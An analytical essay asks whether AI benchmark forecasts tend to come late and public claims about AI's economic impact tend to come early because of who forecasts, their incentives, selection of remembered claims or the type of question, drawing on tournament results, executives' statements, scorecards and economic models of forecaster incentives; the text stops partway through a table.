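# Who Forecasts AI Benchmarks and Who Forecasts AI Impact: Is the Difference in Their Errors Real?

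## The pattern and who produced each half of it

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern AI systems' test scores, and others concern AI's effects on work, business and public life. In recent years the two kinds have tended to be wrong in opposite directions. Scores have often risen sooner than forecasters expected, while the big effects on jobs and the economy have often come later than people announced, or have not come yet. The podcast host Patel (2025) gave a popular version of this idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing that models grow more impressive at the pace forecast by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the pace forecast by people who expect it much later.

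The people who forecast AI test scores are mostly not the people who make claims about jobs. Tournament entrants and researchers supply most of the score forecasts, often for prize money. Executives, software sellers and commentators make most of the well-known claims about impact, and hardly anyone pays them for being accurate. So the opposite errors could come from the forecasters, their rewards or the questions, and they don't by themselves show that test scores are easy to raise and workplaces are slow to change.

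A *benchmark question* is a forecasting question about an AI system's score on a fixed, published test. An *impact question* is about AI's effect outside tests, such as revenue, adoption, productivity, jobs or public concern. A forecast is *late* if its date is too late or its value too low, and *early* if its date is too early or its value too high.

### The benchmark half: the Hypermind contests

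The best-known late forecasts come from a tournament that began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned it on Hypermind, an online platform where people earn money by forecasting. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, each with a fixed date and rule for settling it, and the organisers score everyone against what happened. Hypermind typically pays forecasters under a *proper scoring rule*, which means that, on average, they earn the most by reporting their true beliefs.

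The entrants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two that became famous were MATH, which has free-answer problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. Both looked hard at the time. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best model scored about 7% on MATH when the test appeared in January 2021, and computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. The best model had reached 44% on MMLU, where blind guessing earns about 25%.

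Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the crowd's forecasts with the first year's results.

| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | Very late |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge across subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | Late |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly late |
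| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Early |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, the range forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. The crowd had not expected AI models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and when Steinhardt first saw that forecast, he was surprised because he thought even 2025 was too soon.

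The crowd's error on MATH was partly bad luck. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and the crowd would have looked far better if it had come out a day later. Its forecast for the next year would still have been far too low. In 2021 the crowd predicted a MATH score of 21% for June 2023, and the actual score was 69.6%.

Steinhardt also asked whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prize pool was $5,000 per test, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, so the average entrant stood to earn about $80 per test. Hypermind's interface also capped how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. For comparison, Steinhardt pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which he had paid around $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026 using a tool without the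 cap. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and complained about the cap, thought the MATH result would very likely have beaten his 95th percentile even without the cap. The surprise on MATH therefore looks real, but the cap may partly explain the size of the miss on MMLU.

A year of practice only partly helped Hypermind's forecasters, who made new forecasts in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result now fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing techniques would already have given 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

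Planned Obsolescence calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, while Steinhardt's first write-up calls them professional forecasters. The difference matters for any argument about groups, because a *superforecaster* is someone selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Hypermind let anyone sign up and compete, so its results are good evidence about a paid crowd but weaker evidence about elite forecasters.

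Forecasters have continued to expect benchmark progress later than it came, including people who follow AI closely. The writer Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By early March, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra judged software forecasts she had made in January much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

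### Measuring late and early

The *outcome percentile* is the point, from 0 to 1, where the actual result falls in a forecaster's stated distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and the actual result is x*, the outcome percentile is F(x*). Values near 1 mean the forecast was late, and values near 0 mean it was early. This measure puts every question on one scale, so it is more precise than saying that a result landed "in the tail" and makes comparison across questions easier.

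Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that next June's best score on a test will be 50 or lower, a 50% chance that it will be 60 or lower, and a 90% chance that it will be 80 or lower. If the best score turns out to be 80, the outcome percentile is 0.90, and the forecast was late. If it is 50, the outcome percentile is 0.25, and the forecast was somewhat early.

On some questions, a lower number means faster progress. Suppose the organisers had asked the same forecaster about the error rate, which is 100 minus the score. A score of 80 is an error rate of 20, and the forecaster gave only a 10% chance to an error rate that low. The raw percentile is 0.10, which would wrongly make the forecast look early. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.90, the same percentile as for the score. Questions about dates need this reversal too, since an earlier year means faster progress.

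A single high outcome percentile is weak evidence of bias. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see one above 0.9 on about one question in ten, because over many questions the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For Steinhardt's own 2022 forecasts, the results a year later fell at 0.41 for MATH and 0.66 for MMLU, which is typical of good forecasting. A bias shows up only when the values cluster toward one end over many reasonably independent questions. MATH and MMLU are related, since the same advances in language models raise both scores, so missing both is weaker evidence of bias than missing two unrelated questions.

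Open Philanthropy (2023) used this measure, with the reversal, on 69 settled questions from a prize tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Across all the questions, the values were spread about evenly, as they would be for unbiased forecasters. Its analyst found errors in opposite directions only after sorting the questions by type. Forecasters had expected progress on benchmarks later than it came, and growth in computing power and numbers of research papers earlier than it came.

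### The impact half

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that demand for radiologists was growing fast and that their average salary had reached $571,000 in 2025.

Hinton's claim about radiologists was early, but nobody can say by how many percentile points, because he gave no distribution and no organiser had written down in advance what would count as being right. Critics therefore choose their own measures. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area against the claim, although technicians run the scanners and radiologists interpret the images.

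Hinton also doesn't fit neatly into the group he represents here, because he is a researcher, and researchers are supposed to be the careful side of the comparison. Like the company leaders who have promised AI workers by a given year, he made his forecast in a public remark with no scoring.

### Two cells out of four

Sorting forecasts by who made them and by the kind of question gives four combinations, and the familiar pattern draws on two.

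| | Benchmark questions | Impact questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tournament forecasters and researchers** | Late (MATH: 12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual) | Outside the pattern |
| **Executives, sellers and commentators** | Outside the pattern | Early (radiologists) |

The top-left and bottom-right cells differ in both the people and the question, and usually in the reward as well, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Suppose that outcome percentiles average 0.9 in the top left and that public claims, if they came with distributions, would average 0.2 in the bottom right. The gap is 0.7. If tournament forecasters average 0.8 on impact questions, changing the question while keeping the people accounts for 0.1 of the gap (from 0.9 to 0.8), and changing the people while keeping the question accounts for the other 0.6 (from 0.8 to 0.2). If they average 0.3 instead,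 the question accounts for 0.6 and the people for 0.1.

### Four candidate explanations

Each of four explanations can account for the two cells that people usually quote. They part ways on the other two.

| Cause | Tournament forecasters on impact | Public claimants on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Late | Early |
| Different incentives | No push toward early, because accuracy pays | Early in public, less so once accuracy pays |
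| Selection of what gets remembered and scored | Little lean in a complete record | Little lean in a complete record |
| Different kinds of question | Early | Late |

Cautious people may enter tournaments and enthusiasts may start companies, in which case each group carries its temperament from one kind of question to the other. This is the population effect. Groups do differ when they forecast similar things. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the public expected progress the latest relative to when it happened, AI experts were less late, and company leaders were slightly early. Some people who forecast AI for a living have also been early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that real progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace they had predicted,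 which they later revised to about 75%.

An executive may privately expect modest change and still announce a revolution, because the announcement attracts customers and investors. This incentive effect can look just like a difference in temperament until the same person makes a private, scored forecast. Steinhardt offers a small hint of the effect among researchers. In 2022 he thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were even further behind actual progress than the crowd. A year later he found that experts who had entered formal forecasts, with some money at stake, did rather well. He attributed the improvement partly to effort and partly to the kind of expert who bothers to register a forecast, but his data cannot separate the two.

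People repeat the surprising forecasts and forget the rest. Hypermind's contest had four tests, and the crowd expected progress too soon on one of them. Planned Obsolescence repeated only the MATH and MMLU results, and Steinhardt's own follow-up a year later concentrated on the same two. This selection is stronger for public claims. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) aims to log "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as misses, including Hinton's. The one hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is closer to a test score than to an effect on the economy. Such a list will contain many predictions that are too early, because a prediction that little will change this year seldom makes the news.

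One possible explanation is that the two kinds of question differ. Benchmarks have clean numbers and visible trend lines, and AI companies work directly on raising them, while effects on the economy also depend on managers, customers, laws and habits. If this is the main cause, the errors should depend on the type of question, whoever answers it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds something like this in one person's work. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and by Nardo's count its technical forecasts mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. For instance, Kokotajlo expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than the one that came. The great strength of this comparison is that it holds the forecaster constant, but it covers only one author. The technical forecasts were also mostly right rather than late,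 so the case supports the impact half of the pattern but not the benchmark half. Nardo also classifies a correct forecast about AI revenue as technical, though revenue is an effect outside tests. Classifying it as impact would weaken the contrast.

These causes can also work together, and some of the evidence fits more than one of them.

### What counts as impact

Nardo's filing problem is general, because "impact" covers things that don't necessarily move together. Revenue is what customers pay. Adoption is how many people use AI and for how much of their work, and productivity is how much more they produce as a result. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will take over many tasks within jobs without replacing the jobs themselves, in which case adoption could soar while employment hardly changed. Public concern is a measure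 of opinion, which may follow the news more than the technology.

Recent forecasts have missed in different directions on different items. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Whether these forecasters were early or late on impact therefore depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by public concern.

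## Public predictions by executives, sellers and commentators

Besides Hinton's claim about radiologists, the misses in AI Forecast Ledger's record came from the AI executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Much of the original wording is about what AI systems would be able to do, which makes it a *capability claim* and not a claim about impact. Even so, people often cite these four as proof that the industry exaggerates what AI will do to work.

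### Four famous claims in their original words

In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists because deep learning, the neural-network method behind modern AI, would "do better than radiologists" within five years. That is a prediction about capability with a deadline of 2021. His advice also implies that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists, but he gave no date or number for that.

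AI Forecast Ledger graded only the implied prediction about jobs, which it counts as met if AI had reduced the demand for radiologists, or their number, by about 2021. The number of US radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, a period that begins two years before the remark and ends two years after the deadline. This growth shows the job prediction was wrong, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, reported that Hinton admits it was. The employment figures don't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

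On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). People who quote the claim usually leave out what Amodei said next, which was that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people did those parts, their productivity would rise. AI would take over the remaining pieces only "eventually". Amodei therefore forecast a change in how people write software, but did not forecast a loss of programming jobs by any particular date.

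Whether Amodei's 90% prediction came true by September 2025 depends on whether "the code" means Anthropic's code or all the code in the world, and on whether a grader counts lines or finished projects. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a measure. That judgment is reasonable, but Amodei had not agreed to it. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for those companies Amodei was right about the direction but gave too early a date.

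Altman's claim is the most clearly about impact and the most hedged. In *Reflections*, an essay from January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) "may" start working in companies that year and noticeably change how much those companies produce. Taken literally, this requires only a few agents at a few companies, and "may" allows for none. Most readers took it to mean that agents would work much as employees do, and on that reading it was early. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called the models amazing but said "They still need a lot of work", and Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy considered agents far from reliable. Newport assumed the failure in the title of an essay, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, but a software developer commented on it that the industry had "genuinely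 changed". A reader comment is weak evidence, but it shows how someone in one trade could think the prediction was right while most people thought it was wrong.

Musk made a pure capability claim in an online interview on 8 April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and press reports quote two versions of it. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes Musk's guess of AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. BusinessLive (2024) quotes a less precise answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Musk dated "probably next year, within two years", or by the spring of 2026. AGI loosely means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, but Musk defined it as AI smarter than the smartest human. Musk also forecast that AI would exceed the abilities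 of all humans within five years, although a year earlier his date for "full" AGI had been 2029, according to The Irish Times (2024).

AI Forecast Ledger marked the 2025 version a miss. Taylor called it "Mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. AI models can beat experts at some tasks while failing at others that most people find easy, and Musk never said how to combine these results into one measure of being smarter.

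| Claim | Type | Deadline | Speaker's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Mix: AI beats radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | "completely obvious" | Early on jobs |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Mix: what AI can write and how much people let it write | September 2025 | "I think" | Early |
| Altman, January 2025 | Impact | End of 2025 | "may" | Early on the usual reading |
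| Musk, April 2024 | Capability | End of 2025, or spring 2026 | "probably" | Early |

Musk's claim, the only one in this list purely about capability, was also too early. If public claims went wrong only because offices and hospitals change slowly, his should have been more accurate than the others.

### Company leaders and commentators on tests

The comparison in the previous section had no entries for executives, sellers and commentators on benchmark questions. Few can be added, because *company leaders*, meaning the heads of AI companies who speak in public, seldom name a test, a score and a date together. The closest settled case is a prediction by Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, who said in 2017 that computers would surpass people on the IQ test within a year. No general-purpose system did, according to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026),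 a website that collects failed forecasts. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has claimed that AI will pass every human test by 2029. AI Forecast Ledger listed that claim as pending in August 2026.

Other capability claims have been more accurate. Taylor quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Todd says Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems, so Schmidt's forecast was on time or a few months early.

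Several larger claims are still open. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029. The stated probability makes this claim much easier to score than most. Musk said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

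In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take "a year or two", though the direction of progress in coding was harder to foresee. This is a recollection, unsupported by a dated list of forecasts. The margin is also wide, since many of the disputed claims concern events only a year or two away.

Commentators sometimes forecast scores. One predicted on social media that a model would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, by the end of 2025, and Taylor puts the best score at 37.2%. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, came much closer. It forecast a score of about 65% by August on OSWorld, which tests how well AI operates a computer. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September and calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", though the score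 came one month late and three points short. But the forecast looked only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay was about a fifth of that period. The 62% was also scored on a revised version of OSWorld that had replaced the original. The revision raised one model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, and both changes are larger than the three-point gap.

These few predictions were all either too early or close to right, while the crowd on Hypermind predicted progress on MATH far too late. This is some evidence for a population effect or an incentive effect, because if the type of question alone explained the errors, public speakers would have been late on tests too. The population effect could come partly from who chooses to work in AI. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are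 very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies developing them.

### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd ranked superforecasters and the public as predicting dates that were too late by the most, AI experts as too late by less, and company leaders as slightly too early. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that when a company leader predicted something within six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

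The forecasts behind the ranking cover tests, revenue, use at work and mathematics.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, higher than most | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd, well above average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
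| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

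METR is an organisation that tests AI models. Its 80% time horizon for a model is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks the model completes four times out of five. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

Two of Todd's five formal forecasts missed, both much too low, and the other three stayed inside their stated ranges. One of those three, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Todd therefore greatly underestimated test scores and may have overestimated revenue, while the superforecasters underestimated both. Todd also gave only a 7% chance to the breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027.

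Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% will take the same time to double from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who adds the same two points expects only 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will expect test scores to rise too slowly, whatever their temperament or incentives.

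The four groups did not all answer the same questions. Superforecasters, experts and the public answered shared questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has no separate group of company leaders, so Todd has to judge them by their public statements, on subjects and dates they chose themselves. The researchers who predicted a major mathematical result for 2054 answered a different survey in December 2024, eight months before Todd joined the panel, and had less evidence. The *AI 2027* figures come from a scenario that describes the course of events its writers thought most likely. That course was earlier than their median, the date they thought equally likely to be too early or too late.

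The finding that leaders were only a little too optimistic therefore compares different things, and it also depends on how one measures error. A six-month forecast that comes true after 18 months is only a year off, but it took three times as long as predicted. In August 2025, Todd formally forecast that models would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, more than four years later. They reached 94% in 13 months, about a quarter of that time. Todd's error is much larger than the leader's in years, but the two are similar as ratios, since Todd's forecast was too slow by a factor of about four and the leader's was too fast by a factor of three.

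It is also unclear how to apply the rule of thumb to longer forecasts. Musk's first version was for about 20 months ahead. If the rule means adding up to a year, AI smarter than any human should arrive by the end of 2026. If it means multiplying by up to three, the deadline is the spring of 2029. The rule is hard to prove wrong because it allows both readings.

### What a list of hits and misses can show

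Todd compares groups, but most scorecards collect claims and mark each one true or false. Their first problem is wording. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) criticizes technology leaders for promising incredible advances in "the next few years" when ChatGPT arrived and promising the same thing two years later. Such claims can't be scored because the deadline keeps moving. The criticism of the wording is fair, although AI's mathematical results in 2026 suggest that Axios was too quick to doubt the advances.

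To score a vague prediction, someone has to fill in the missing details, such as a deadline. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gave this a deadline of 2021 and marked it failed. It also lists Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, as wrong for saying in 2016 that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to surpass people in vision, hearing, language and general cognition. But a company can sensibly set a goal it expects to miss, so missing the goal doesn't show that its forecast was wrong.

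Public speakers also rarely give probabilities, so a count of their misses is weak evidence of their judgment. AI Forecast Ledger recorded one hit among five settled claims. If each speaker had been 70% sure and the outcomes were independent, the chance of one hit or none would be about 3%, and the speakers would look overconfident. If each had been 50% sure, the chance would be 19%. At 30%, a fair reading of Altman's "may", it would be 53%, and the record would be unsurprising. The record is therefore consistent with both reckless speakers and honest ones who named possibilities they thought unlikely.

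Grading claims that something will happen "by" a certain year also can't detect forecasts that were too late. Suppose ten commentators each name a different year, from 2025 to 2034, by which AI will do some task, and it first does the task in 2029. At the end of 2026, a scorecard would show two misses, both too early, and eight pending claims. By the end of 2034, it would show four misses and six hits. Five of those hits named a year later than 2029, one of them five years too late, but all five would count as fully correct.

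In 2024, according to Taylor, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. No model did, and Taylor marked the forecast false, but AI appears to have solved one about nine months after the deadline. If that solution holds, the AI researchers who, by Todd's account, expected such a result around 2054 were off by about 28 years, yet a forecast of "by 2054" would be scored as correct. Outcome percentiles avoid this problem because they use the whole forecast distribution and show whether the event came earlier or later than expected.

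The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so its failure rate among settled claims is 100% by design. Its entries go back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. Such entries show that experts have sometimes been decades early in predicting a narrow, well-defined ability, but the archive can't be used to estimate how often experts are early.

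Taylor's review covers 12 settled forecasts about 2025. Taylor calls them a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The results are therefore a poor guide to what most people in the industry believe. One forecast was correct, one was partly correct, and Taylor judged the other ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own from 2023, underestimated it by predicting that models would still fail a certain kind of word puzzle. The correct forecast came from Marcus, who said that no AI system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

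The only hit in AI Forecast Ledger's record, unlike the misses, began as a bet. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Because the two had money or reputation on opposite sides, they had to agree in advance on what would count, so no later scorer had to guess what either of them meant.

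### Commentators who grade themselves

A few commentators publish a full list of forecasts in advance and later grade all of them, which prevents scorers from choosing the claims and leaving out forgotten failures. The best-documented example is the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the AI industry that ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report grades its own predictions, and for 2018 to 2025 it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions published in 2025 scored 45% with half credit, the second-lowest figure for any year.

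The rate varies by topic. These figures cover the predictions published from 2018 to 2024, and leave out topics with three or fewer.

| Topic | Predictions | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The predictions about industry, which cover adoption, products and company behaviour, did better than the ones about research, which seems to contradict the familiar pattern. Adding the ten verdicts from 2026 brings industry down to 68% and leaves research at about 64%. That four-point difference is too small to be meaningful with 11 predictions in one group and 18 in the other.

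The topics also don't match the distinction between benchmark and impact questions. I roughly sorted by hand the full list in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Four predictions were about scores on published tests or places on a leaderboard, and the writers marked all four as hits. Another 11 were about whether people would use, buy or watch AI products. Six of those were hits, one was partial and four were misses. All four misses overestimated uptake. They included forecasts that a major retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents and that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the most-watched on the streaming site Twitch.

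Here the same people did better on tests than on uptake, and their misses on uptake were early, which fits the idea that errors depend on the type of question. But they made only four benchmark predictions, and the writers recorded them only as hits, so nobody can tell whether those forecasts were late. The writers erred the opposite way on investment in humanoid robots, which they expected to trail off in 2025 but which rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They also predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model by 2024. They marked this as a miss, though they say events later overtook it.

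The writers grade their own predictions, and may do so generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The leading model scored 90.88% with 2.44 billion parameters. They marked a hit because another model scored 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many. They also predicted that new audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers, and marked a hit because two companies each claimed over a million users, who need not be developers. Marking both as partials would lower the overall hit rate from 48% to 45%. The writers publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can check each one, which they can't do for most people who claim a good record.

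Their predictions have no probabilities either, so a 48% hit rate could reflect good judgment about unlikely events or poor judgment about likely ones. The writers say most of their predictions are about events that rarely happen, and a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would occur could score better while saying nothing useful. They also say they write every prediction to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, but one of the nine they published for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027," which gives no threshold.

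## How incentives change what a forecaster says

Because of the incentive effect, paid forecasters and public speakers could make very different forecasts even if they believed the same things.

### One belief, two rewards

Suppose two people each think there is a 20% chance that AI will handle half of a certain bank's customer calls by the end of next year. The first is paid for accuracy under the *Brier score*, a common proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

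A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% gets a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64 if it happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and reporting any other number would make it higher.

| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty at a 20% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
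| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For a belief p and a report q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second part, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The first part is zero only when the report equals the belief.

The second person is a public speaker who can either announce "it will happen" or say nothing. The announcement brings immediate attention worth G. The speaker gains a further B if the prediction comes true and loses C through embarrassment if it doesn't. Silence earns nothing, and saying "there is a 20% chance" probably earns little more. For a speaker who believes the chance is 20%, the announcement is worth G + 0.2B − 0.8C on average.

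With G = 1, B = 2 and C = 1, the announcement has an expected value of 0.6, so the speaker gains by confidently predicting something they think probably won't happen. If the penalty for a wrong claim is 3 instead of 1, the expected value falls to −1 and the speaker does better to keep quiet. In general, the speaker gains from the announcement when the probability they assign to the claim is above (C − G)/(B + C), which is 40% in the second case. When the immediate attention is worth at least as much as the penalty for being wrong, any probability above zero is enough.

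The penalty for a wrong claim depends on whether audiences remember it. If they hold only one wrong claim in four against the speaker, a penalty of 3 falls to 0.75 on average, and the announcement is again worth making.

Attention alone doesn't explain why claims about AI's impact tend to predict it too early. A forecaster who wants attention has just as much reason to claim confidently that AI will change nothing, if that is what gets noticed. Incentives favour early forecasts only when those forecasts are rewarded more than others, as they are for someone selling AI.

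### How economists model the choice

Economists have studied this problem mainly in their own profession. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who all have the same information about the economy. In their model, employers reduce a forecaster's pay according to the squared error and add a bonus for the publicity from naming exactly the right number. Forecasters who name the same right number share the publicity.

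Forecasters who share the same beliefs all forecast the average expected outcome if only accuracy matters, but they spread out their forecasts if only publicity matters. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they all say 2%, each has a 50% chance of being right and getting a hundredth of the publicity. One who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. People keep switching until 50 of them say 2%, 25 say 1% and 25 say 3%, when nobody gains by moving. Their forecasts then differ even though their beliefs are the same.

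Their average forecast is still 2%, which is correct. More generally, Laster and colleagues show that the average stays unbiased when outcomes above and below the middle are equally likely, because too many high forecasts make low ones more profitable. The model therefore explains why some forecasters take extreme positions, but not why a whole group would lean the same way.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two other rewards: a reputation for being well informed and a prize for the closest forecast. In its model, each forecaster combines what everybody expects with some private evidence. Suppose everybody expects a test score of 60, one forecaster's private evidence points to 80, and the two sources are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then 70, halfway between them.

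A forecaster who cares about reputation has a reason to say 65 instead of 70. Clients know that the public expected 60, so if they believe the forecaster is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 70 that the private evidence pointed to 80. But the forecaster expects the result to be about 70, which would make that evidence look ten points off. If the forecaster said 65, clients would infer that the evidence pointed to 70, and the forecaster would probably look better informed.

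In a large contest where the closest forecast takes the whole prize, the same person would say about 72. Most rivals stay fairly near 60, so few will compete for the prize if the result is far from 60. Forecasting a little further from 60 only slightly reduces the chance of being right but noticeably reduces the competition.

| Reward | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
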